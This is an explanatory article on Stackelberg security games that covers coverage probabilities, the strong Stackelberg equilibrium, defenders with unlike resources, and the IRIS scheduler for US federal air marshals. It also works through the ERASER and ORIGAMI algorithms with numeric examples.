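# Security Games with Unlike Defender Resources: Federal Air Marshal Scheduling and the Failure of Algorithms for Identical Resources

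## What is a security game, and how can a defender's resources differ?

A security game is a two-player mathematical model of guarding places against someone who can choose where to strike. The defender has a limited number of guards, dog teams or patrol boats, and cannot protect every place at once. The attacker watches long enough to learn how often each place is protected, then strikes one of them. Because an attacker could find the gaps in a fixed routine, the defender assigns the guards at random and must decide how likely each place is to be protected. Equal odds everywhere are usually a poor choice, because some places matter more than others and some are more attractive to the attacker.

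The model comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and security agencies have used it in practice. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two programs based on it. ARMOR places checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns US federal air marshals to flights. The airport's dog teams are interchangeable, but air marshals are less so, because a marshal's current location limits which flights that marshal can take.

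### Targets, payoffs and coverage

The compact form of the model that later work mostly uses comes from Christopher Kiekintveld with Jain, Pita and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*. It starts from a list of targets, the things an attacker may strike, such as airport terminals or flights. A resource is one unit of protection that the defender can assign: one guard, one dog team. Each target comes with four numbers, two for each player, depending on whether a resource is protecting the target when the attack comes. Their example of one target runs like this:

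| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker's payoff | −10 | 30 |

If the attacker strikes target $t$, the defender's payoff is usually written $U_d^c(t)$ when $t$ is covered and $U_d^u(t)$ when it is uncovered. The attacker's corresponding payoffs are $U_a^c(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$. Covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered, so guards at other targets, or a second guard at the same target, do not change them.

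A security game need not be zero-sum, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. An attacker may care about publicity or the cost of mounting the attack, which may matter little to the defender. Both players may even benefit if the attacker switches from a vital, well-guarded target to an unguarded one of little value.

A joint schedule is one complete assignment of every resource, and it is what game theorists call a pure strategy of the defender. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over joint schedules, in effect a weighted lottery that the defender draws from each day. The chance that target $t$ has protection under that lottery is its coverage probability, $c_t$. With two guards and four targets, say, there are six possible pairs of targets to protect, and $c_1$ is the sum of the probabilities of the three pairs that include target 1. Given the coverage probabilities,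 the defender's expected payoff from an attack on $t$ is

$$U_d(t,c) = c_t\,U_d^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_d^u(t),$$

and the attacker's has the same shape with $a$ in place of $d$. If a guard protects the target in the table half the time, an attack there is worth −7.5 to the defender and 10 to the attacker. Coverage has to reach 0.75 before the attacker's expected payoff falls to zero.

So both players' expected payoffs depend on the lottery only through one number per target, the probability that the target is covered. For 100 targets and 10 guards there are about 17 trillion joint schedules, as Jain and colleagues point out, but only 100 coverage probabilities. It is therefore tempting to choose these probabilities directly and work out the rota afterwards.

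### Why the defender moves first

In a security game, the defender commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker observes it before choosing, whereas in most textbook games the players choose at the same time. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist who used the idea to study competing firms, and they call the defender the leader and the attacker the follower. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, use a small game to show that committing to a strategy the follower can observe can help the leader. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

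| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Up, because Up gives the leader one more than Down whichever column the follower picks. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 2.

Now suppose the leader commits, visibly and irrevocably, to Down. The follower's best reply becomes Right, and the leader gets 3. The commitment must be irrevocable because a leader who only announced Down would want to switch to Up at the last moment, and the follower would expect this.

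The leader can do even better by randomizing. If the leader commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower still prefers Right, which gives an expected payoff of 0.51 against 0.49 for Left. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 3 = 3.49, and it rises towards 3.5 as the probability of Up approaches 0.5 from below.

The follower must know the probabilities in the leader's mixed strategy but not which action was drawn. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from randomly choosing a pure strategy and then committing to it. In the game above, a follower who saw the result of the coin flip would play Left after Up and Right after Down, and the leader's average payoff could not exceed the 3 it gets by committing to Down. In a security setting, the follower is an attacker who has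 watched a terminal for months and knows that dogs are there two days in five, but not whether they will be there tomorrow.

### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

At exactly even odds, the follower in the small game is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader gets 3.5 only if the follower chooses Right. Without a rule for ties, the leader would have no best strategy, because it could always find a slightly better one. The standard rule is that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the solution under this rule is called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

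In a security game, let $\Gamma(c)$ be the attack set: all the targets that give the attacker the highest expected payoff when coverage is $c$. The defender then solves

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{t\in\Gamma(c)} U_d(t,c),$$

where $c$ ranges over the coverage that some mixed strategy can produce. The inner maximum is the friendly tie-break. The attacker picks only among the best targets and, among those, strikes the one the defender minds least.

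A more cautious defender might ignore their own payoffs and keep the attacker's best payoff as low as possible by solving $\min_c \max_t U_a(t,c)$. This is the minimax strategy. In a zero-sum game, it is equivalent to maximizing the defender's own payoff, because the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Every target in the attack set gives the attacker the same payoff, so the defender's payoff is also the same for each, and the tie-break has no effect. Outside zero-sum games, the two problems can have different solutions, and whether they do depends on how freely the defender can move protection between targets.

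### Schedules and resource types

So far each guard has protected one target, but a guard's assignment often covers several. For example, a patrol boat passes a string of docks, and an air marshal flies out and then back. A schedule is a set of targets that one resource covers in one assignment. In the notation of Korzhyk and colleagues, $S$ is the set of all schedules, $\Omega$ is the set of resources, and the function $A$ gives the list $A(\omega)$ of schedules that each resource $\omega$ can take. A joint schedule gives each resource one schedule from its own list or leaves it idle. Resources are identical, or homogeneous, when they all have the same list and do the job equally well at the same cost. When only some resources share a list, it is convenient to group them into resource types, such as all the marshals who start the day in Chicago.

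An important condition in security games is that any part of a schedule is also a schedule, so a guard who can cover targets 1 and 2 together can also cover just one of them. Korzhyk and colleagues proved in 2011 that under this condition, if the attacker strikes only one target, every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a minimax strategy, whether or not the game is zero-sum. Roughly, this is because the defender can always reduce protection on one target without changing the rest, and so never has a reason to leave the attacker better off than necessary.

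Their counterexample shows what happens without it. One guard chooses between the schedules {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The attacker gets 5 from target 1 if it is uncovered and 2 if it is covered, and 4 or 3 from target 2. Targets 3 and 4 are never worth attacking. The defender gets 9 or 10 from an attack on target 1, but −3 or −2 from an attack on target 2. If the guard covers {1, 2} with probability $x$, the attacker expects $5-3x$ from target 1 and $4-x$ from target 2. The minimax strategy covers {1, 2} all the time, which holds the attacker to 3, but the attacker then chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2. The strong Stackelberg strategy covers {1, 2} half the time and {3, 4} the other half, because $x = 1/2$ is the highest value at which target 1 is still as good for the attacker as target 2. The attack then falls on target 1, and the defender gets 9.5.

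One objection to the Stackelberg model is that real attackers may not watch the defender, or may not be able to see plain-clothes officers. Without observation, the natural model is one in which both sides choose simultaneously. Its standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In security games with a single attack, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly the minimax ones. If every part of a schedule is itself an allowed schedule, the defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can play it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. Air marshals do not satisfy this condition because they must fly complete tours. A marshal could in theory travel one leg as a civilian, but would have to convince the attacker that they would not intervene in a hijacking. Korzhyk and colleagues generated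 1,000 random games for each of many settings, with ten targets and identical resources. With one attack, the two solutions disagreed in fewer than 6% of games, even where the condition failed. That is reassuring, though random payoffs and schedules are only a rough substitute for an airline timetable.

The friendly tie-break has a similar weak spot. Its usual defence is that the defender can shift the odds by a hair and make the attacker strictly prefer the desired target, as the leader did above with 49.9 to 50.1. Schedules can make that impossible. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, give a case with one guard and two schedules, {1, 2, 3} and {4}:

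| Target | Attacker: uncovered / covered | Defender: uncovered / covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | 2 / −2 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 | 3 / −3 | −2 / 2 |
| 4 | 4 / −8 | −3 / 30 |

If the guard takes {1, 2, 3} with probability $x$, the attacker expects $1-2x$ at target 1, twice that at target 2 and three times that at target 3. At $x = 1/2$ all three are worth zero to the attacker and target 4 is worth −2. The tie-break sends the attacker to target 2, and the defender expects 50. But target 3 is the most attractive at any $x$ below one half, and target 1 is at any $x$ slightly above it. Target 2 is never the attacker's single best choice, so a defender who changes $x$ slightly to break the tie gets about zero. Guo and colleagues propose optimising only over outcomes that the defender can bring about, which here means $x$ close to 9/14, an attack on target 4 and a defender payoff near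 8.8.

Across ten larger settings, with 400 to 800 targets and three or five identical guards, Guo and colleagues found that in 18% to 38% of random games, the defender's predicted payoff under the strong Stackelberg solution was higher than the payoff that solution could guarantee. In 4% to 14% of the games, a different strategy guaranteed a higher payoff.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, have since proved more broadly that in almost all leader-follower games, if the leader's best commitment is randomized, the follower has an equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. "Almost all" here refers to games with arbitrary payoffs. Security games repeat the same four numbers per target across a vast number of joint schedules, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them. In general games, the leader can nearly always recover almost the whole payoff by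 slightly adjusting the probabilities, but Guo and colleagues found that a defender with rigid schedules may not be able to make that adjustment. Zero-sum games avoid the problem because replies that are equally good for the attacker are also equally good for the defender.

### Three kinds of difference

Guards can differ in where they can go. In *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching*, Wu, Xu and colleagues describe tiger habitat in Northeast China where villagers and professional rangers both patrol against poachers. Each villager patrols one area of two kilometres by two at least twice a week for the whole season, while a ranger covers several areas a week and changes them from week to week. In the notation above, villagers and rangers have different lists $A(\omega)$. Once schedules contain two targets, this difference in eligibility alone can make the game NP-hard,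 which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

Resources can also differ in how well they protect a target. *Preventing Illegal Logging*, by Mc Carthy, Tambe and colleagues, models forest patrols in Madagascar using experts' estimates that communal police on a short patrol stop loggers with probability 0.9 and local volunteers with probability 0.7. Volunteers are less effective because they have to call for backup, and the loggers may leave before it arrives. Coverage therefore depends on effectiveness as well as presence. A volunteer who never leaves a stretch of road gives it protection of 0.7, whereas the basic model would assign it 1.

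In the Madagascar model, a day of police patrol costs 8 units and a day of volunteer patrol costs 5, in proportion to pay, so a budget of 40 buys five police patrols or eight volunteer ones. Cost doesn't matter when the defender's team is fixed, as it is for air marshal schedulers, who have to work with the marshals they have. If the defender is also choosing whom to hire, the make-up of the team becomes part of the problem, and so does its cost.

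All of these guards work for one defender with one set of payoffs. The problem is different when several defenders have conflicting aims, such as city and federal police who worry about different neighbourhoods. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (Song, Ling and Fang, 2023) shows that schedules can leave such a game with no equilibrium.

### When coverage is implementable

When guards have schedules, a defender cannot always choose coverage probabilities first and find the guard assignments later. Coverage probabilities are implementable if some mixed strategy produces them. Jain and colleagues give a simple example of probabilities that are not. One guard defends three targets and can take either of two schedules, {1, 2} or {2, 3}. Suppose the defender wants to protect targets 1 and 3 half the time each and never protect target 2. These probabilities add up to one guard's worth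 of time, but they are not implementable because both schedules include target 2.

No rota can produce this coverage, because a guard who covers target 1 or target 3 also covers target 2. If the guard takes {1, 2} with probability $p$ and {2, 3} with probability $q$, the coverage is $(p,\ p+q,\ q)$, so target 2's coverage is always the sum of the other two. For example, $p = q = 0.5$ gives $(0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5)$.

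Unwanted protection for target 2 can hurt the defender. The defender may want the attacker to choose target 2, and guarding it pushes the attacker to a more important target. The guard in the earlier example was better off spending half the time on worthless targets for the same reason. An algorithm that treated $(0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5)$ as feasible would compute an outcome for the defender that no assignment of the guard can produce.

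If the guard could cover just part of a schedule, the defender could get exactly the desired probabilities here by covering {1} half the time and {3} the other half. But this approach may still fail when guards differ in eligibility. Korzhyk and colleagues allow partial schedules throughout their 2010 paper, yet they found a game with only two unlike guards and four targets where no rota produces the computed probabilities.

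## What does scheduling federal air marshals involve?

The Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed, undercover officers on passenger flights to deter hijackers and stop them if they act. It is part of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also runs US airport checkpoints. On 11 September 2001, the service had 33 marshals in the air. By March 2016 it employed thousands, according to *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

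Even thousands of marshals cannot cover most flights. US airlines operated about 29,000 flights a day when IRIS was new, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009). Cost-benefit researchers writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimate that marshals can be on little more than 5% of flights. The true figure is classified, and the researchers are not neutral, since they consider the service a waste of money.

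The law limits the choice of flights. TSA may put marshals on any passenger flight of a US airline, and must put them on flights the Secretary of Homeland Security judges to be high-risk. Long nonstop flights like those hijacked in 2001 have priority. Marshals may not fly on foreign airlines, and on international routes the destination country must agree to let armed officers enter and leave.

The service also picks some flights directly. It may send marshals when a known or suspected terrorist holds a ticket, or when a presidential inauguration or a summit is near. After police uncovered the liquid-explosives plot of August 2006, TSA ordered extra coverage of flights from the United Kingdom. The service randomizes its choices among the remaining flights, where it has no specific warning and an attacker could exploit a pattern.

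### Tours and home cities

A marshal has to be in the right city to board a flight, and the flight then takes the marshal to another city. *IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the scheduling program, gives the example of a flight from El Paso to New York. If no marshals live in El Paso, one must fly there first to protect that flight. One marshal also cannot take both a 10:00 flight from New York to Los Angeles and a 10:30 flight from London to Chicago.

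Each marshal is therefore assigned a tour, a sequence of flights that starts and ends in the marshal's home city. Each flight after the first must leave from the city where the previous one landed, and late enough for the marshal to make the connection. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) adds a window before and after each flight for boarding and disembarking. In the terms of the last section, a tour is a schedule.

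Working hours restrict tours further. *Federal Air Marshal Service* (Sherman, 2024), testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO, describes the guidelines that auditors found in 2020. The guidelines normally limited domestic shifts to ten hours. Marshals were to rest for at least 12 hours after up to eight hours of domestic flying, and for at least 16 hours after more than eight. The service did not check actual hours against these guidelines at the time. By August 2024 it had designed a report to do this but was not yet using it to manage its staff.

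Marshals are not interchangeable because they live in different cities. For example, a Chicago marshal can fly from Chicago to Frankfurt and back, and a New York marshal can fly from New York to Frankfurt and back. If eight marshals live in Chicago and two in New York, and the New York flights become the more attractive targets, the defender can't simply reassign Chicago marshals to them, as it could if all ten were interchangeable. The Chicago marshals would first have to travel to New York, which takes time and may break the rules on working hours.

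All marshals with the same home city can fly the same tours, so each city gives one resource type. A tour belongs to only one type because it must start in the marshal's home city, but marshals of different types can cover the same flight. For example, a New York marshal might fly to Chicago, go on to Frankfurt and return directly to New York, covering a Chicago–Frankfurt flight that Chicago marshals also cover. The scheduler therefore can't solve the problem separately for each city.

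### How IRIS turns flights into a game

A team at the University of Southern California built IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) for the service. The user enters the number of marshals in each home city, the list of flights, the conditions that make a tour legal, and information about risk. The program builds every legal tour, computes the four payoffs for each flight, and solves the resulting game with ERASER-C, a method that assigns probabilities to tours instead of to joint schedules. It then draws a sample assignment that the service could fly. Schedulers can draw another sample, change an assignment by hand, or alter the inputs and solve the game again.

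This shrinks the problem, much as coverage probabilities do for single targets. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, there are 120 ways to assign three guards to ten fixed pairs of targets, but the program uses only ten probabilities, one for each pair.

Tsai and colleagues explain that the targets should be individual flights, because an attacker can strike any one flight. Treating each tour as a single target would be simpler, since one marshal would protect one target and the constraints would disappear, but it models the wrong game. In their example, flights A and B have medium value, C is extremely valuable and D is worth very little. Marshals must fly A with B, or C with D. If the two pairs have the same total value, a defender who treats pairs as targets will protect them equally, even though C is the most valuable flight.

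Suppose, using numbers that are not from the paper, that flights A and B are each worth 5 to the attacker, C is worth 10, and D, an empty plane on its way to pick up passengers, is worth nothing. An attack on a protected flight also yields nothing. If one marshal splits the time evenly between the pairs A/B and C/D, the attacker can expect 5 from striking C and 2.5 from striking A or B. If the marshal instead flies C/D two-thirds of the time, the attacker can expect about 3.3 from striking A, B or C. Both pairs have a total value of 10, but C/D needs more protection because the attacker can ignore D.

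Entering payoffs for each flight by hand would be impractical. At Los Angeles airport, experts could enter four numbers for each of a handful of terminals, but there were 2,571 flights to a single region of the world in one week, which would require 10,284 numbers. IRIS users instead enter values for attributes such as the cities at each end, the flight path and the number of passengers, and a formula combines these into payoffs for each flight. The formula follows a standard method of estimating terrorism risk from threat, vulnerability and consequence. In a restricted trial on real data, the user had to enter 114 values, however many flights there were. A scheduler with specific intelligence can still override the payoffs for any flight.

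This makes the program usable, but the quality of the schedule then depends on the formula. A mistake in the weight given to, say, flight paths over cities would shift thousands of payoffs in the same direction.

### What the tests measured

In their published tests, Tsai and colleagues used one week of real flights between the United States and a part of the world they call Region A, which has five larger countries and some small ones. They made up small, medium and large sets of marshal numbers for the same home cities. They chose the other inputs at random and kept them the same throughout.

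| Part of Region A | Flights in the week | Legal tours |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 873 | 1,181 |
| Countries 1–2 | 1,147 | 1,403 |
| Countries 1–3 | 1,528 | 1,660 |
| Countries 1–4 | 1,845 | 1,975 |
| Countries 1–5 | 2,033 | 2,114 |
| All of Region A | 2,571 | 2,416 |

With few marshals, a week's schedule for Country 1 took an average of 3.65 minutes over 20 trials on a computer with two gigabytes of memory, and no case in the experiment took more than 15 minutes. These problems have many flights but few tours per flight, so the scheduler has little choice in how to cover each one. If every tour is one flight out and one back, the average flight appears in about 2.7 tours for Country 1 and in fewer than two for the whole region. A week with more connections, or one that allowed longer tours, could be much harder to schedule.

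Tsai and colleagues then compared the IRIS schedule with two simpler kinds of randomization. In the uniform policy, the marshals in each city cover every tour they can reach with equal probability. The weighted policy favours tours in proportion to what the attacker stands to gain. For example, with two marshals, ten flights worth 10 and one worth 100, it covers the valuable flight all the time and each of the others 10% of the time. They scored each policy by the defender's expected payoff when the attacker picks the best target. Over the whole region, the weighted policy scored 9% below IRIS and the uniform policy 19% below. IRIS also scored highest in every part of the region.

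IRIS's win is unsurprising because the score uses the same payoffs and perfectly informed attacker that IRIS assumes when it optimizes. The comparison therefore measures how much worse the simpler policies do if the model is right. It doesn't test whether real attackers watch for months, work out probabilities and share the experts' view of which flights are valuable.

The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Adding 100 to every defender payoff would leave the best schedule unchanged, but it would turn a 19% gap, between 10 and 8.1, into a gap of less than 2%, between 110 and 108.1. The ordering would stay the same, and so would the finding that a week of real flights was small enough to solve.

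Jain and colleagues did not attempt a field test, which would be hard to design. They say it would require alternating between old and new schedules for six months to a year while the number of travellers, the economy, world politics and the attackers all stayed the same. Attackers who respond to what they observe would also respond to the alternation, so they would behave differently than under either method alone. The team regards the agencies' decision to adopt the software as perhaps the most conclusive evidence of its merits. That decision shows that schedulers trusted the program and could work with it, but they know no more than researchers do about attacks that did not happen.

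### From pilot to routine use

The service was reviewing a working version of IRIS in December 2008. It concluded from its own evaluation that the program met its requirements, but did not disclose the details. In October 2009, it began using IRIS in a limited pilot for international flights. A later chapter in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and other members of the same team, also describes the service as using the models for international flights.

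GAO's 2016 audit reports in a footnote that officials confirmed using a program called Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling to randomize international coverage and make it less predictable. The audit also describes how officials decided where marshals would go before anyone ran the program. Each year the service divided its marshals between domestic and international flights based on its travel budget and staff numbers, aiming to cover as many flights as possible, without considering risk. Officials then met every quarter and used intelligence reports to decide what percentage of US airlines' flights to cover for each country and airport. They reviewed those choices monthly, selected flights, and only then used the program to check that the pattern was unpredictable.

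Solving the game that Tsai and colleagues describe determines the coverage of each flight. According to GAO, officials had decided much of that coverage beforehand. Both descriptions can be true if officials' percentages enter IRIS as constraints or through the payoffs, but no public document states that they do. Either way, the split between international and domestic flights is decided first, so an optimal schedule for international flights can't correct a poor split.

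By 2018 the software used a different method. *Scaling-up Stackelberg Security Games Applications using Approximations* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) describes it, citing private communication with Avata Intelligence, the company then managing the software. The software treated the problem as a zero-sum game and solved it by column generation, which builds the defender's lottery from complete joint schedules and adds a new schedule only when it improves the result. The computation took hours, and the operators stopped it before it finished. Marshals can still fly the schedules from an interrupted run, because the lottery consists of real assignments, but it may not be the best lottery available.

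This account is second-hand, and it dates the deployment to 2011 rather than 2009 as earlier accounts do, perhaps because Sinha and colleagues count from the end of the pilot. Still, it is the only public description of how the software ran in later years, and the run time it gives is far longer than the 15 minutes of the first tests. This may be partly because the problem grew. Sinha and colleagues put the number of international flights leaving the United States at 3,500 a day, while the original trial covered 2,571 in a week. The daily figure probably overstates the marshals' problem, because they cannot fly on foreign airlines. The company also switched to a zero-sum game for speed, which means the model can no longer let the attacker and defender value a flight differently.

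### The service today

In her 2024 testimony, Sherman gives the service's budget as $735 million for fiscal year 2023 and its request for 2025 as $843 million, both below the 2012 peak of $966 million. In March 2018 the service stopped setting annual targets for the number of domestic and international flights to cover. GAO had asked the service to base those targets on risk, and closed the request as no longer valid. Sherman does not mention IRIS, so it is unclear whether the service still uses it, and in what form.

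Other work has drawn marshals away from passenger flights. Between 2019 and 2023 the Department of Homeland Security sent groups of more than 200 to the Mexican border for duties such as escorting detainees. The department's inspector general later questioned the value of these deployments. FEDweek's *IG Questions Value of Deploying Air Marshals for Border Service* reports that TSA had set no measurable goals for its everyday operations and so could not tell how the deployments had affected its main mission. Marcus reported in *The Independent* that about 200 marshals moved to deportation flights for Immigration and Customs Enforcement in the summer of 2025 (*Hundreds of Federal Air Marshals sent to guard Trump’s ICE flights*). AVweb's *Air Marshals Shift to Deportation Duty* adds that the department had authorized up to 250, and that the Air Marshal National Council, which represents marshals,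 warned of weaker security on commercial flights.

In the model, such a transfer lowers the number of resources of certain types. The effect on coverage depends on the marshals' home cities. Losing 200 marshals evenly across all home cities would reduce coverage everywhere, while losing 200 from one or two cities could leave some tours unstaffed, because marshals based elsewhere could not fly them.

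### Deterrence, and what stays secret

The marshals' visible task is to stop hijackings in progress, but officials describe deterrence as one of their main contributions. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that TSA, which spent about $800 million on the marshals in fiscal year 2015, had no information on whether they deter anyone or how well they detect or disrupt threats. Officials answered that deterrence is hard to model and measure. GAO agreed but suggested ways to study it, such as simulations in which testers play would-be attackers, or covert tests in which testers choose their own method of attack and the agency sees which defences they avoid.

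TSA has since commissioned several studies, including one on how adversaries shift to other targets when they notice a defence. Officials told GAO that the results had informed decisions about security measures, and GAO closed its recommendation. Sherman's testimony does not give the findings, which would be useful for a security game because the whole calculation depends on how the attacker is assumed to react to visible protection.

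GAO's public report omits the exact number of marshals, the share of flights they cover and the details of the deployment strategy. The risk formulas inside IRIS and the service's evaluation of the program are also confidential. Researchers who want to test a new algorithm on the air marshal problem therefore have to make up the number of marshals, and usually the tours and payoffs as well. Sinha and colleagues, for example, used random test problems with ten marshals, 1,000 tours and five flights in every tour.

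## How are games with identical resources solved?

The most direct way to solve a security game is to list every joint schedule and search for the best lottery over the list. A standard method for leader-follower games does this with linear programs. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers can solve large ones quickly. For each target, the method finds the defender's best lottery among those that make that target the attacker's best choice. It then keeps the best of these lotteries.

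Each of these programs has one unknown for every joint schedule. This was manageable at Los Angeles airport, where six dog teams had 784 possible assignments. But 10 guards and 100 targets give 17 trillion joint schedules, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 138 terabytes.

Kiekintveld and colleagues avoided listing the joint schedules by working with coverage probabilities. If the guards are identical and each protects one target, the defender chooses the probability $c_i$, between 0 and 1, that each target $i$ is covered. The probabilities $c_1,\dots,c_n$ can sum to at most $m$, the number of guards. For instance, two guards could cover four targets with probability 0.5 each, or two targets with probability 1 each. This works only if some lottery over joint schedules produces the coverage the defender picks. For identical guards, one always does, as proved below.

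### ERASER

The 2009 paper turned this idea into a program called ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources):

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & d\\
\text{subject to}\quad & a_t\in\{0,1\},\quad \textstyle\sum_t a_t = 1,\\
& 0\le c_t\le 1,\quad \textstyle\sum_t c_t\le m,\\
& d-U_d(t,c)\le (1-a_t)\,Z,\\
& 0\le q-U_a(t,c)\le (1-a_t)\,Z\quad\text{for every target } t.
\end{aligned}
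$$

The unknown $a_t$ is 1 for the target that the attacker strikes and 0 for all the others. $Z$ is a constant larger than any difference between payoffs. For the attacked target, the right-hand side is zero, so $d$ cannot exceed the defender's expected payoff there. For every other target, the limit is too loose to have any effect.

The last line makes $q$ at least as large as the attacker's payoff from every target and equal to the payoff from the attacked one, so the attacked target must be one of the attacker's best. If several targets tie, the solver can set $a_t=1$ for the one that allows the largest $d$. This matches the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which breaks ties in the defender's favor.

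Because each $a_t$ must be 0 or 1, ERASER is a mixed-integer program, a type that can take exponentially long in the worst case. Korzhyk and colleagues remove the yes-or-no unknowns by solving one ordinary linear program for each target $t^*$. With identical guards, the program is

$$\max_c\ U_d(t^*,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_a(t,c)\le U_a(t^*,c)\ \text{for every } t,\quad 0\le c_t\le1,\quad \textstyle\sum_t c_t\le m.$$

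This is the standard method with coverage probabilities in place of joint schedules. A game with 100 targets needs 100 small programs. The total time therefore grows as a fixed power of the number of targets. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and consider such problems tractable.

A zero-sum game needs only one linear program, because the defender's goal is to minimize the attacker's best payoff. The program minimizes $q$ subject to the same limits on coverage and to $U_a(t,c)\le q$ for every target $t$.

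### ORIGAMI

Kiekintveld and colleagues also found a method, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), that needs no linear program. With no guards in place, the attacker strikes the most valuable target. Covering that target lowers its value to the attacker until the second most valuable target is equally attractive. The defender then has to cover both, in proportions that keep them tied, until a third target joins them. The set of tied targets grows in this way until the guards run out.

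To bring the attacker's payoff from target $t$ down to a level $q$, the defender needs coverage of

$$c_t=\frac{U_a^u(t)-q}{U_a^u(t)-U_a^c(t)}.$$

Take a zero-sum game with two guards and four targets, worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 to the attacker if unprotected and nothing if protected. The formula becomes $c_t=1-q/v_t$, where $v_t$ is the target's value. ORIGAMI goes through these steps:

| Attacker's best payoff | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ | Guards needed |
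|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.15 |

Lowering the attacker's payoff to 2 would take 2.15 guards, more than the defender has, so the process stops between the last two rows. At the second-to-last row, three targets are tied and 1.125 guards remain. Each further unit of reduction in the attacker's payoff takes $1/10+1/8+1/5=0.425$ of a guard, so the remaining guards lower it by about 2.65. The final coverage is 0.765, 0.706, 0.529 and 0, and the defender's expected loss is 2.35.

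A defender who covered all four targets half the time would lose 5, because the attacker would strike the first target. A defender who guarded the top two targets every day would also lose 5, because the attacker would strike the third.

No other plan can hold the attacker below 2.35. Doing so would require coverage above 0.765 on the first target, 0.706 on the second and 0.529 on the third, which adds up to more than two guards. The fourth target needs no protection because it is worth only 2 even when unguarded.

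The paper's printed pseudocode reverses the test for running out of guards, so the loop would stop while guards were still available. Anyone programming the method is better off following the paper's explanation.

### A formula for the same answer

When a guard stops every attack and leaves the attacker with nothing, the result has a closed form. It comes from Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*. Sort the targets by value and suppose that the top $k$ receive some protection. Their coverage must add up to $m$, which gives

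$$q=\frac{k-m}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}1/v_i}.$$

In the example, $k=3$ gives $q=1/0.425=2.35$. With the correct $k$, $q$ lies between the value of the last protected target and the value of the next one. With $k=4$, $q$ would be 2.16, which is more than the fourth target's value of 2, so that target would need negative coverage. The same formula gives an expected loss of 4.71 with one guard and 1.08 with three, so a third guard would reduce the defender's expected loss by about 1.27 per attack.

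The formula also speeds up the calculation. ORIGAMI may have to update $n$ targets in each of $n$ rounds, so its running time can grow in proportion to $n^2$. Lerma and colleagues find $k$ by splitting the undecided targets at their median value, computing $q$ and discarding the half that the result decides. The work is proportional to $n+n/2+n/4+\dots$, which is less than $2n$, so the time is proportional to $n$. If guarded targets can still be worth something to the attacker, their method takes time proportional to $n\log n$. For a million targets, $n^2$ is a trillion and $n\log_2 n$ is about 20 million.

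### When a guard cannot remove all the value

ORIGAMI has to stop before using all the guards if some target keeps part of its value to the attacker even under constant guard. If an attack on the first target in the example were worth 4 to the attacker even with a guard there, perhaps because the attempt brings publicity, the defender could hold the attacker to 4 with coverage of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on the top three targets. That would use 1.7 guards. The remaining 0.3 could not lower the attacker's payoff, because the first target would already have a guard every day.

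Putting the spare coverage on the second target would only remove that target from the tie. In a zero-sum game this would make no difference. In other games it could hurt the defender, because the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and a larger tied set is more likely to include a target where an attack does the defender little harm. ORIGAMI therefore makes the tied set as large as possible and leaves surplus guards idle.

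### Why the defender's payoffs drop out

None of these steps uses the defender's payoffs, yet the resulting coverage is also optimal in games that are not zero-sum. Suppose that, in the original example, a successful attack costs the defender 3 at the first target, 8 at the second and 20 at the third. With the coverage above, the attacker is indifferent among the three targets and strikes the first, where the defender's expected loss is 0.71.

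The defender can't improve on this by moving some protection from the third target to the first, because the attacker would then prefer the third target, where the defender expects to lose more than 9.4. Any such move fails for the same reason. All the guards are already in use, so extra coverage on one tied target has to come from another, and the attacker switches to whichever target lost protection. Getting the attacker to choose a target outside the tied set doesn't work either, since the defender doesn't have enough guards to push the attacker's expected payoff at every tied target below that target's value.

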